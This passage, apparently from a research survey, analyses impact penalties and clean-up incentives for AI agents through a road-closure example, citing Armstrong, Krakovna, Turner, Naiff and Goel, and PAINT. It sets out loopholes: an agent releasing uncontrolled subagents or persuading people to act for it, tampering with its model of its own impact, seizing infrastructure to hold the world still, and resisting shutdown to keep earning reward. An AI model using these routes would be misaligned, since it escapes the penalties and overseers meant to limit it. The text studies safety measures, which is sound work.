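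where α is the rate of harm that the designers will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate near 1 in 20. The guarantee that average harm will settle at or below α holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It requires that a high enough weight always leads to the default action and that the default is harmless. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that counts ethical violations in games, Overman and Bayati report violation rates close to their targets.

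This answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about how to set the penalty's weight, but only for harm that people can tolerate while they learn from it. If the city accepts a rate of 5%, an agent that closes a road every day can ruin the drains about 18 times a year. The update also requires the loss to be observed. An inspector can report a concrete barrier at 15:05, but if a roadbed takes three years to collapse, the closures that damaged it would be recorded as harmless until then, and each would have lowered the weight.

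### Ranking the limit above the task

Instead of looking for the right balance, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, places the impact limit above the task. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown.) The agent maximises a sum of five utilities,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

which reward it, in order, for waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The fourth is a form of attainable utility preservation for an agent that sees only part of the world. It averages, over a set of auxiliary measures, the change in what the agent expects compared with doing nothing.

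The gaps between the weights turn the sum into a ranking. If the task utility lies between −B and B, no choice can gain more than 2B on the task. An action with an impact of at least c loses at least α₄c. The task can therefore never pay for such an impact, provided that

α₄ / α₅ > 2B / c.

With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the ratio has to exceed 200, which rules out both the concrete and the cones. The cones have a deviation of 0.01 and beat doing nothing only when the weight is below 98, so the agent leaves the road open. A workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, mentions a variant that ignores impact up to a margin τ. With τ at 0.05, the cones no longer incur a penalty, and the penalty for the concrete is still large enough to rule it out. But the designers then have to choose τ well, much as they had to choose β.

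The two versions also use different baselines. The 2025 version assumed the world would stay unchanged if the agent did nothing, so it would have penalized the agent for rain that fell during its turn. In the workshop version, Nayebi uses a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the present step, but the weather still changes and other people still act.

Nayebi proves that the ranking works exactly in a game with one round. For several rounds, a further theorem limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, and this limit shrinks as errors in learning and planning shrink. However, the theorem's conditions are severe, and it covers only agents that give the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. The safety margin for impact, which is at most α₄, has to exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount per round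 and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄. This means 8γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1, so γ must be below 1/9.

The construction is also still theoretical, and Nayebi writes that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Its impact term compares expectations only one step ahead, so it penalizes the agent for weakening a roadbed only if one of the auxiliary measures tracks the roadbed's strength.

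## How lasting damage escapes a penalty

A comparison at 16:00 penalizes concrete only if the concrete is still there. Suppose the agent pours a barrier at 14:00, breaks it up at 15:50 and washes the rubble into a drain, which blocks it. At 16:00 the road is open, as it would have been without the agent, so the deviation is 0 and so is the penalty, whatever its weight. If the agent loses nothing by removing the barrier, concrete regains its lead of 0.019 over cones. It rains that evening, and the blocked drain leaves the road under water from 20:00 to 23:00.

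A measure that included the state of the drain would have detected the damage at 16:00. Designers who forgot to include the drain could compare later, say at 21:00, but then a flood that began at 22:00 would carry no penalty.

Some penalties depend on a single final moment even though they charge the agent at every step. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review one by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that charges for the change in deviation:

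γ · d(after the step) − d(before the step).

When the penalties are summed over a whole run, with each step discounted by γ, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀ · d_T, where d_T is the deviation at the last step, T. This suits a temporary goal, because the agent isn't penalized for a closure that it has reversed by the end. But it also isn't penalized for a flood that starts after the end. And if the agent can prolong its run, it can reduce any remaining penalty. With a γ of 0.99 per minute, the penalty is 30% of the final deviation after two hours and only 9% after four.

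### How far ahead a simulation must look

Simulating inaction after each step lets a designer penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it takes the action that causes it. Krakovna and colleagues simulate one future in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the start, and compare the two at every later step.

Turner and his co-authors compare the two futures at a single later step. This is simple to compute, but Krakovna's group points out that it misses anything that happens after that step. It can also miss effects that have ended by then. In the rubble example, the simulation starts at 15:50. The road is dry two hours later, flooded five hours later, and dry again nine hours later, so of these three comparisons only the one at five hours would detect the flood.

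Comparing every later step means designers don't have to guess the right one, but they still have to decide how fast the weights decline. In this table, the road has a deviation of 1 while it is flooded. If the roadbed collapses three years later, the deviation is 1 from then on.

| γ per minute | Share of the weight on the flood | β needed for cones to beat concrete | Share of the weight on the collapse |
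|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.000003 | About 7,000 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.9999975 | 0.00045 | 42 | 0.019 |

The β column refers to the flood. Only the last setting extends far enough into the future to give the collapse noticeable weight, but it spreads the weight over so many years that a three-hour flood counts for almost nothing. Designers could use the largest deviation at any simulated step instead of an average. That would count both kinds of damage in full, but also give full weight to the least reliable forecasts.

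If the simulation stops after a fixed number of steps, even an agent that doesn't want a flood gains by postponing damage. In a simulation that covers one day, rubble that takes a week to block the drain has a lower penalty than rubble that blocks it tonight.

Assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards can also lead to penalties for harmless plans. Cones that the agent puts out at 14:00 stay on the road in the simulation, because the simulated agent never collects them. A measure that checks only whether the road is open would treat them like concrete. Reachability measures distinguish the two, since clearing cones takes a minute and clearing concrete takes hours. Naiff and Goel mention a harder case, a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. Every turn of the wheel then changes the simulated future a great deal, so the car is penalized repeatedly for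 steering. Krakovna calls this the "winding road" problem in the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, and says it still needs a solution. Comparing the car with one that never set out would add no penalty for staying on the road.

One way around this is to judge a whole plan. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses its policy for a period of time and compares the result with doing nothing for that period. The road agent's plan would then include collecting the cones. But effects that begin after the period still go unpenalized, and the agent regains some incentive to offset its effects during the period.

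### Machines that carry on after the agent stops

Under stepwise inaction, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, because its action and the baseline are the same. It can therefore avoid a penalty by setting up another machine to do the damage later. Suppose β is 1 and each action is compared with the baseline by its effects one minute later. At 13:50, the agent switches on a second machine that waits two minutes and then pours concrete. At 13:51, the road looks as it would have looked anyway, so switching on the machine incurs no penalty, and the agent does nothing from then on. The plan scores 0.999, whereas an agent that poured the concrete itself would score −0.001.

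In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) worked out this loophole for attainable utility preservation. In his gridworld, a robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button, and its penalty depends on changes in how well it could reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot, or subagent, and before giving it legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Building the subagent never changes how soon the first robot could walk to the red button, so there is no penalty. Afterwards the first robot stands still forever, and the subagent can do anything that doesn't force the first robot to move.

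Simulated inaction closes part of this gap. Krakovna argues under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the penalty would cover the creation of a subagent if the auxiliary reward counted the red button as pressed whoever pressed it, and if the subagent pressed it at some point in the simulation. Designers could meet both conditions by rewarding any state other than the one before the subagent existed, since a busy subagent can hardly avoid changing the state. Armstrong replies that a penalty above zero isn't enough. Designers set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do its job, and a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary rewards may do that job at a lower penalty than any safe plan.

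If the baseline is inaction from the start, standing still no longer brings the penalty to zero. What a subagent can achieve then depends on what the measure covers:

| The measure penalizes | Example | Effect of a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Relative reachability | None; the agent still has to keep its abilities |
| Any change in the agent's own abilities | Attainable utility preservation | The agent and subagent can gain power together, but the agent can't become weaker |
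| Changes in the world | Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables | None; it doesn't matter which machine causes a change |

In the same gridworld, the short way to the blue button runs close to the red one. The robot has to make a long detour, because going near the red button would increase its ability to press it. A subagent can take the short way, since its position doesn't affect how soon the first robot could reach the red button. This works only if the first robot can't control the subagent. If the subagent obeyed when the robot shouted "go south", the robot's ability to get the red button pressed would rise, and so would the penalty. The loophole therefore gives an agent a reason to release machines it can't control.

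Designers might try to include the subagent's abilities in the measure, but they would need a definition of a subagent. Armstrong doubts that a workable definition exists, and compares a subagent to a boulder that rolls past the red button. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning towards the button, just as a hard-wired machine's program does. Naiff and Goel note that the agent could persuade a person to act for it, so it might not need a machine.

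Relative reachability can also fail to restrain powerful agents, even though subagents don't defeat it directly. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough agent can do drastic things and still be able to reach every state. For example, an agent with a fleet of demolition machines could pour concrete across every road in a city and still be able to clear them all by evening.

These are arguments and small constructions, not experiments with trained agents. Armstrong accepts that a large set of auxiliary goals would place many constraints on a subagent, but he expects an intelligent agent to find ways to satisfy them, since he found some himself. The most promising repair is to measure the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities. Overman and Bayati's scheme allows this because it accepts any scoring function. An overseer could score the predicted state of the road, and the score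 would reflect the concrete no matter which machine poured it.

### Two agents with the same job

Comparing outcomes with and without the agent can also fail when somebody else would have done the same thing. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a case, which Armstrong first noticed, where two AI systems have the same task and each would take over all of it if the other failed to act. Each can calculate that its own impact is near zero, because its inaction would change almost nothing, even though their combined impact is very large.

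For the road, the effect can be worse than a missing penalty. Suppose that if the agent did nothing, a backup would pour concrete with probability p and would otherwise leave the road alone. The penalty counts any difference in the probability that the road is open at 16:00. If the agent pours concrete, the deviation is 1 − p, because the road might have stayed open without it. If the agent uses cones, the deviation is p, because the road might have had concrete on it. The scores are

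concrete: 0.999 − β(1 − p)

cones: 0.98 − βp.

With β at 1, concrete scores higher than cones whenever p is above 0.4905. At a p of 0.9, concrete scores 0.899 and cones score 0.08. The penalty now pushes the agent towards the damage, because a blocked road has become the normal state. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the cones, but it would still miss most of the concrete's damage. If the backup would have used cones instead, the same formula would favour cones, because it penalizes each agent for departing from what that agent expects the other to do.

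A single agent could create this situation for itself. In Arbital's version, the agent builds a backup during one task. This seems to add no impact because the two together take the same steps the agent would have taken alone. On the next task, each can discount its own impact because the other would do the task anyway. Designers could require the agent to count how its present actions affect the impact of later tasks, but it would then have a reason to prepare for those tasks, for example by influencing its programmers to choose ones with less impact.

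A simpler fix is to compare with a world in which neither agent runs. This works for two road agents that the city bought together. The comparison is harder when the backup belongs to another company, or when the agent has not built the backup yet.

### An agent that limits its own choices

Attainable utility preservation measures what an agent could do, so the agent can lower its later penalties by giving up options. Suppose the road agent must walk past the control box for the city's traffic lights, and one of its auxiliary goals is to operate the box. At n steps from the box, this goal is worth 0.9ⁿ. The agent starts ten steps away, passes within two steps, and finishes ten steps away on the other side. The value rises from 0.35 to 0.81 and falls back again, so the rise and fall add up to 0.92.

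If the agent first fits a time lock that keeps it out of the box for 26 steps, the value of the goal immediately drops to 0.9²⁶, or 0.06, a change of 0.28. Moving closer during the 16-step walk no longer changes the value, because the agent would have to wait for the lock wherever it stood. The total change therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.28. The lock opens ten steps after the agent arrives, and the agent then has the same access as before.

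An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. People do this when they expect temptation, for instance by leaving their credit cards at home. The road agent has no such reason, since it never planned to touch the traffic lights. It restricts itself only because the formula counts actions it could have taken. A rolling horizon causes a different inconsistency, in which the agent would later act against its earlier plan.

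Some of these restrictions are welcome, such as an agent locking itself out of a city's traffic lights. But Armstrong regards subagents as one example of this more general problem. An agent could acquire a powerful machine and make itself unable to use it for anything except its main task. Its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals would stay the same, and so would its penalty. The penalty, which designers wanted to limit the agent's abilities, would then limit only its actions.

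This happens because the formula searches over the agent's own possible actions. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world, such as whether the road is open at 16:00, works like an ordinary reward and gives the agent no reason to change what it could have done. Designers who still want to measure abilities could calculate them as if the agent had all its original actions. That would deal with a block in the agent's software but not with a lock on the box, because the lock is part of the world and would keep the agent out even if it had all those actions.

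### When every act changes everything

Designers who base a penalty on changes in the world must account for how sensitive the world is to small causes. Suppose they base it on the number of variables an agent affects. Arbital points out that moving a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy, so every act affects every variable and counts as having the maximum impact. Cones and concrete then incur the same penalty, as they did when the job included drilling the road surface, so the penalty can't make the agent choose cones, whatever its weight.

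Designers might not discover this in testing. An agent with a simple model of its surroundings may predict that most of its actions leave most things unchanged, and the penalty then works as intended. A more capable version could learn that everything affects everything, and the penalty would then stop distinguishing between its plans. Arbital warns that by then the agent might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

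The standard fix, which Armstrong and Levinstein adopted, is to compare probabilities that the agent can estimate in advance. In a simplified example, suppose a storm comes if an odd number of 1,001 small events happen. The agent controls one event and predicts each of the others with 99% accuracy. Its choice always decides whether the storm comes, but changes its estimate of the storm's probability by only 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than two in a billion. An ordinary act therefore has almost no measured impact, while a machine that steers storms on purpose has a large one.

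Arbital objects that this confuses what the agent knows with what happens. An agent might, for example, be free to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. If the list of variables included the number of people in hospital, the penalty would count the poisoning, because that total is predictable even when the victims aren't. The objection is stronger for harm that no variable on the list records.

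Even an agent that considers only predictable effects can give too much weight to effects nobody cares about. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years by amounts the AI can estimate. If impact is measured by how much mass ends up somewhere else, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial by comparison.

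### Keeping the world still

A penalty for changing the world can also give the agent a reason to control it. Suppose the closure leaves the city's buses running late, with a deviation of 0.2. The agent could take over the traffic lights to return almost every bus to its timetable, reducing the deviation to 0.05. The takeover would raise the agent's score by 0.15β unless the measure also includes who controls the lights.

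In Arbital's extreme versions of this, an AI might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it, or spread across galaxies to keep everything in its expected place. Under stepwise inaction, the agent gains nothing by correcting past effects, but it can still prepare for future ones. In Arbital's example, an AI paints cars with tiny machines that quietly build a weather-control system, so that nothing it does in its next task will disturb the weather.

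The penalty should limit how far such an agent goes. Doing nothing scores 0, so if the task is worth at most 1, the agent rejects any plan with an expected penalty above 1. The penalty for a network of machines across the galaxy should easily exceed 1. However, the agent would build the network to keep the measured difference small, so this limit helps only if the measure counts the machines themselves.

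Very improbable events can have a similar effect. If an agent sees a one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of a trillion, the expected penalty is 1,000, and the agent will neglect its task to reduce that chance. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could approach zero, so an agent would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities even smaller. Attainable utility preservation also divides by a quantity that can become small, which is what the agent could achieve by doing nothing. Designers can avoid the problem by capping the penalty, but then an agent that has already reached the cap receives no further penalty for additional damage.

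All these calculations also depend on the agent's model of the world. If the road agent removed drains from its map, it would predict no flood and expect no penalty. Naiff and Goel think an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its model of its impact than with its reward signal, because a false model of impact leaves it free to pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem. One protection they suggest is a separate classifier trained on people's ratings of impact. Designers would train it after the main model understands the world, so that later changes in that understanding would be less likely to distort the classifier.

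### Whether a measure can do without human values

Impact penalties appeal to designers partly because they seem to avoid having to specify what people value. Some critics argue that penalties can't avoid this, and that no measure can be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure weighs planetary orbits and human lives by a formula, without regard to what people value. A measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe may also forbid useful work, and if designers relax it, they have to decide which changes are acceptable.

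Arbital uses Yudkowsky's example of an AI asked to paint all cars pink. Owners will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI shouldn't prevent that by obscuring their vision. Designers might therefore exempt everything that follows from completing the task from the penalty. But if the paint contains machines that copy themselves, their spread also follows from completing the task, so it would be exempt too. People can tell the two consequences apart because they mind only one of them, but an impact measure that relied on that preference would no longer be neutral about values.

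A neutral test might check whether a side effect usually follows from doing the job. Most ways of painting a car make its owner notice, but very few release self-copying machines. Arbital describes a problem with this test when the job is shutting down a nuclear plant. People would want an AI to be unusually careful about radiation, even if a typical shutdown released some.

Turner doesn't think the problem needs a complicated answer. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a reader argued that a robust measure would have to include specific facts about its surroundings. For example, the reader said, responsibility for a vase broken by Alice and Bob's son Carl depends partly on Carl's age. Turner replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. He and other defenders also say that nobody has shown a catastrophic plan with a low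 measured impact.

This reply is a fair challenge to the critics, who have no proof that a neutral measure is impossible. Armstrong's unrestrained subagent comes closest to a counterexample, but it only walks around a small grid. Still, the lack of a detailed example of a catastrophe is weak support for any particular measure. An agent that loses reward to a penalty has a reason to search for plans just outside the penalty's definition, and it may search better than the people who wrote the definition. The success in SafeLife doesn't settle this, because those agents could not build a successor or alter their own options.

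Naiff and Goel take a middle position. They believe that a measure of impact has to reflect what people care about, but that learning this is easier than learning everything people value. A measure of impact needs to be accurate only for small effects, as long as it recognizes that large ones are large. It can also err on the side of caution. People agree about impact more often than they agree about value, so that even Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact. If people do disagree, designers can use the highest estimate:

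d(A, B) = the larger of d_A and d_B,

where d_A and d_B are the impacts according to two people, A and B. For the road, an engineer who worries about drains would then outweigh an official who doesn't. With millions of people, though, almost every act would seem important to somebody, and the agent might be unable to do anything.

Recent work on practical systems often gives up neutrality. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps stepwise inaction as its baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) relies on a contract that lists what to protect, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the likely state of a listed item compared with doing nothing,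 and the agent can't freely reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. Such a contract could rule out concrete that takes a day to remove, but it would protect the drains only if somebody had listed them.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline for measuring change from a reference value for judging how well an agent performs. With a reference value, designers would check whether the outcome is worse than some standard, instead of how different it is from the baseline. One standard, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a person. The road agent would then have to do about as well as the city's own staff, so using concrete would fail the standard if the staff would have used cones. But designers would need a way to score the whole result, including the drains, and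 impact penalties were meant to avoid that difficulty.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for a specific harm on agents built from language models. The agents could do favours for one another, and some favours would harm an absent team. Penalizing this harm cut its rate among those favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. The penalty left more than half of the harm in place even though the designers had named it in advance. The paper also tested automatic reports of later errors caused by an agent's changes. The results suggest that these reports can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. The reports use observed effects instead of simulated ones, so they suit damage that appears within a few rounds and can still be repaired.

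Even if no measure is reliable enough to control an agent's choices, one might still help decide what to show people. Arbital suggests that an AI could list a plan's largest effects, and its operators could use their own values to decide whether to approve it. A city official would reject a plan to close a road for an hour if "drain blocked, flood likely this evening" came near the top of the list. But that warning would appear only if the agent's simulation ran past 20:00 and its map still included the drain.

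## Undoing what the agent has done

If the official misses that warning, the drain will be blocked by evening, and the city may want the agent to come back and clear it. An agent that repairs its damage could make up for some failures to foresee it. But impact penalties don't always give the agent a reason to repair damage, and some discourage it.

### Which effects should go

Researchers usually describe offsetting as a fault. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths where it would have been without the cure. Turner (writing as TurnTrout) gives the same example in *Worrying about the Vase*. The cure was meant to reduce deaths, but the formula counts that reduction as a deviation like any other.

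A temporary goal requires this kind of reversal. The city wants the road at 15:00 to be as it would have been without the agent, and the agent offsets its effect by collecting the cones.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests separating good offsetting from bad by having an agent reverse states that were only a means to its task and leave the task's consequences alone. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but a robot that rescues a vase should not put it back in danger. The closed road doesn't fit this division, because the closure is the result the city ordered and it still has to end at 15:00. If surveyors measured the road during the closure, their measurements should stay. A time-limited order therefore has to state which results expire.

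It also matters how long the agent has waited. Naiff and Goel think that some short-term offsetting may be desirable, and that even the undesirable kind may do little harm. Reversing old changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. If a barrier the agent put up has stood for five years, residents may have built a playground behind it, and removing the barrier to make the world as it would have been without the agent would send traffic through the playground. So the duty to clean up needs an end date too, after which people should decide whether to undo a change.

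### When the baseline already contains the concrete

Suppose the agent ran out of cones and poured concrete, and it is now 15:00. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the present step on includes the concrete.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for losing options. Suppose a world has only two states, road open and road blocked with concrete, and that pouring the concrete takes 30 minutes and clearing it takes two hours. With a reachability discount of 1, these times don't matter, and each state counts as fully reachable from the other. The agent therefore gets no penalty whether it clears the road or leaves it blocked, so it will leave the concrete if clearing it would lower its reward at all.

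With a discount of 0.99 per minute, clearing the road even carries a small penalty. Once the road is open, the agent would need 30 minutes to block it again, so the reachability of the blocked state falls from 1 to 0.74. Averaged over the two states, the loss is 0.13. The open road has become much easier to reach, but relative reachability does not count gains.

Attainable utility preservation counts gains as well. In the earlier example, pouring concrete changed the values of the auxiliary goals by 9 in total, on a scale of 30. Clearing it reverses that change, but the scale is now what the agent could achieve by doing nothing on a blocked road, which is 21. Clearing therefore costs more than pouring did:

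| Measure | Pouring | Leaving it | Clearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discount 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.99 | 0.35β | 0 | 0.13β |
| Attainable utility preservation | 0.30λ | 0 | 0.43λ |

In his 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout criticised measures that penalise fixing a vase as much as breaking one. The penalty he and his co-authors proposed a year later also penalises both equally.

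Simulating the future doesn't restore the incentive. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The simulation predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent receives the penalty then. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. Likewise, the road agent receives its penalty for the cones at 14:00, and collecting them at 15:00 doesn't cancel it.

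*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent driving a car that accelerates towards a red light and a pedestrian. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing. The collision is therefore the default outcome, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. Krakovna concludes that a baseline which removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to stop a delayed effect that the agent has already started.

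Inaction from the start works much better for a temporary goal. Suppose the city gives the agent 1/60 of a point for each minute that the road is closed between 14:00 and 15:00, and deducts 0.01 for each minute that the road differs from the world without the agent. The agent gains a net 0.0067 for each closed minute in that hour and loses 0.01 for each one afterwards. An agent with cones will close the road at 14:00 and reopen it at 15:00, although nobody has told it to reopen the road. Now suppose the agent has used concrete, which takes two hours to clear, and will run until 18:00. From 15:00, it would lose 1.8 points by leaving the concrete there and 1.2 by clearing it, so it clears the concrete.

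These incentives disappear if scoring ends at 15:00. The same baseline would also lead the agent to undo work meant to be permanent. If the city wanted the road closed permanently and awarded the full point at 14:00, the agent would receive the point and reopen the road at 14:01.

### Writing the clean-up into the task

Vika proposes keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and dealing with bad offsetting through the task reward. Designers would reward the agent only in states where the task remains solved. An agent rewarded for every minute the vase is safe would lose reward by putting it back on the belt. The reward per closed minute applies the same idea to a result with an end time.

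She has another version for tasks that give rewards only occasionally, in which the inaction baseline resets to the last state that earned a reward. This works for the vase, because the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline. It fails for the road if the city pays at 15:00 for a completed hour, because the baseline then resets with the concrete in it, leaving the agent in the same position as under stepwise inaction. The city would have to withhold payment until the road was open again.

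Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harm that comes with solving the task. Many tasks have no distinct solved state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to avoid being shut down. A temporary goal weakens this last objection because the reward eventually stops. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered offsetting unsolved and called for a new baseline.

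For one known effect, however, a clean-up clause can work even with a baseline that discourages clean-up. Suppose the closed hour counts for 0.9 and an open road afterwards for 0.1, and the agent is penalised using attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction. Leaving concrete on the road loses the 0.1, while clearing it adds a penalty of 0.43λ, so the agent clears it if the weight λ is below about 0.23. Pouring concrete and clearing it in time for the full 0.1 scores 0.9991 − 0.73λ, while cones score 0.982, so the agent prefers cones from the start if λ is above about 0.024. Any λ between those values produces both behaviours the city wants.

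The clause has to reward the agent for the road being clear rather than for each barrier it removes, because an agent that earns 0.05 per barrier removed has a reason to put up more. The clause also covers only what the city thought to mention, so the agent may still dump the rubble down the drain.

Turner's 2018 post proposes a whitelist, which permits a few kinds of change and penalises all others. The agent sorts what it sees into objects and takes a penalty when an object changes in a way that isn't on the list. Designers could permit "barrier to open road" without permitting the reverse. Turner tested such an agent in 100 randomly generated gridworlds. With reasonable levels of sensor noise it caused no side effects, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. He didn't test clean-up, and he lists several gaps. The method doesn't track changes to information, so the agent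 could pass a magnet over a hard drive without penalty. A very slow change may pass for noise. The agent would also be "clingy", trying to stop other people from making unlisted changes.

### Plans that can be aborted

Clean-up at the end of a task doesn't help if somebody stops the task partway through. Yudkowsky (2016) addresses this in *Abortable plans* with his example of the self-copying machines that paint cars pink. A shutdown button might stop only the AI, whereas an abort button would make all the machines, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves.

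What makes a plan abortable is work that the AI does beforehand. It has to design the machines so that an abort instruction will work at any time and with a minimum of further action. The condition covers every moment of the plan:

for every time t, the impact of (the plan up to t, followed by the abort) stays small.

Reachability asks for less, because it asks only whether some route back exists. An abortable plan must already have the route prepared.

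For the road, the cones meet the condition throughout the hour if the truck stays nearby, and concrete meets it until it sets. A repair that needs a trench across the road is harder. If the crew has cut the trench by 14:20, switching off the agent leaves it open, and aborting means filling it with gravel that must already be on site. Halfway through a job like this, finishing may be the quickest way to reach a harmless state. An official who presses "abort" because something is going wrong might then see the crew keep working for half an hour, and would need some way to tell whether the agent was disobeying.

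An abort is also only as reliable as the things that have to carry it out. If the AI has released a trillion machines and one in a billion fails to respond, a thousand remain that can still copy themselves.

The plan and the abort together must have low impact compared with doing nothing, so the idea has the same problem as before with cancer cures. If somebody aborts a treatment programme after half the patients have recovered, making them ill again would reduce the net impact, measured literally. Designers would have to mark the recoveries as effects to keep, just as the city has to mark the surveyors' measurements.

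### Learning to put things back

Designers can't write an abort plan for every situation, but an agent can learn by practice how to restore its surroundings. Robotics researchers had a practical reason to try this, because a robot that learns by trial and error needs thousands of attempts, and a person usually has to reset the scene after each one. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that reduces this work.

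The agent learns two policies, which take turns acting. The forward policy is rewarded for doing the task. The reset policy then takes over, and is rewarded more the closer it brings everything to a starting state. For a simulated running robot, for example, the reset reward is high when the robot stands upright near where it began. Both policies learn from the same recorded experience.

The reset policy also has a veto. Before the agent carries out an action that the forward policy proposes, it estimates Q_reset(s, a), the total reset reward that it could expect after action a in state s. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this is simply the probability that the agent could put things back. The agent acts only if

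Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

Otherwise it makes an "early abort", dropping the proposed action and handing control to the reset policy. If the reset policy fails in N attempts, the agent asks a person for a manual ("hard") reset. Since a single estimate may be badly wrong in an unfamiliar state, the agent usually combines estimates from 20 networks.

One of their mazes resembles the choice between cones and concrete. It has two goals with the same reward, but the agent can never leave one of them. The forward policy treats the goals alike, while the reset policy blocks the way to the trap. With a Q_min of 0.9, a road agent that expected to clear cones with probability 0.99 and concrete with probability 0.3 would never pour the concrete. Unlike a penalty, the veto would hold however much better the concrete closed the road.

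In another small maze, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without adding to the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. The larger tests used simulated robots. In one, an arm pushed a puck that it could knock out of its own reach:

| Change in the puck task | Effect on hard resets | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold (Q_min raised to 80, on a scale up to 100) | 33% fewer | Nearly the same |
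| One reset attempt, compared with ordinary training | 64% fewer | – |
| Four reset attempts instead of one | 2.5 times fewer again | Less than 25% lower |

On a task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as usual. It also ended with a higher reward, apparently because the agent spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. This is tolerable when the agent is risking a puck, but less so when it is risking a city's drains. Their method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. The method works only if the agent can complete the task in at least one way that it can reverse, so it would rule out drilling a sample out of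 the road.

Aiming for the starting state causes a further problem outside the laboratory. Krakovna and colleagues point out that reset policies of this kind use the starting-state baseline, which gives an agent reasons to interfere with changes it didn't cause. A road agent that tried to restore 13:59 exactly would put back a parked car that its owner had driven away. Eysenbach's group also notes that a real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors whether it had reset the scene. A road agent that couldn't see into the drain, for example, would wrongly count its reset as a success.

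### Asking for help at the right moment

An agent that calls a person only after N failed attempts has wasted all N. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, instead train the agent to recognise that it is stuck. Their method, PAINT (proactive agent interventions), treats a state as irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to a starting state without outside help. A mug that has rolled off the table and out of the agent's reach counts, even though a person could easily pick it up. This condition is weaker than permanent damage because it depends only on what the agent itself can undo.

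PAINT relies on the fact that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. Any record of the agent's activity therefore splits into a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, and a person only has to find the boundary. They check whether the middle state is reversible, which shows which half contains the boundary, then repeat the process on that half. In a record of 200,000 steps, this takes about 18 checks.

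PAINT uses the answers to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a state is reversible. When an action leads to an irreversible state, the agent gets a reward slightly below the task's minimum for as long as it is stuck. When the estimated probability falls below 0.5, the agent asks for help. The person then resets the scene and labels the latest record on the same visit.

| Simulated task | Labels PAINT needed | Resets |
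|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | 8,748 | About 750 |
| Crossing a maze with trenches | 3,260 | Fixed schedule |

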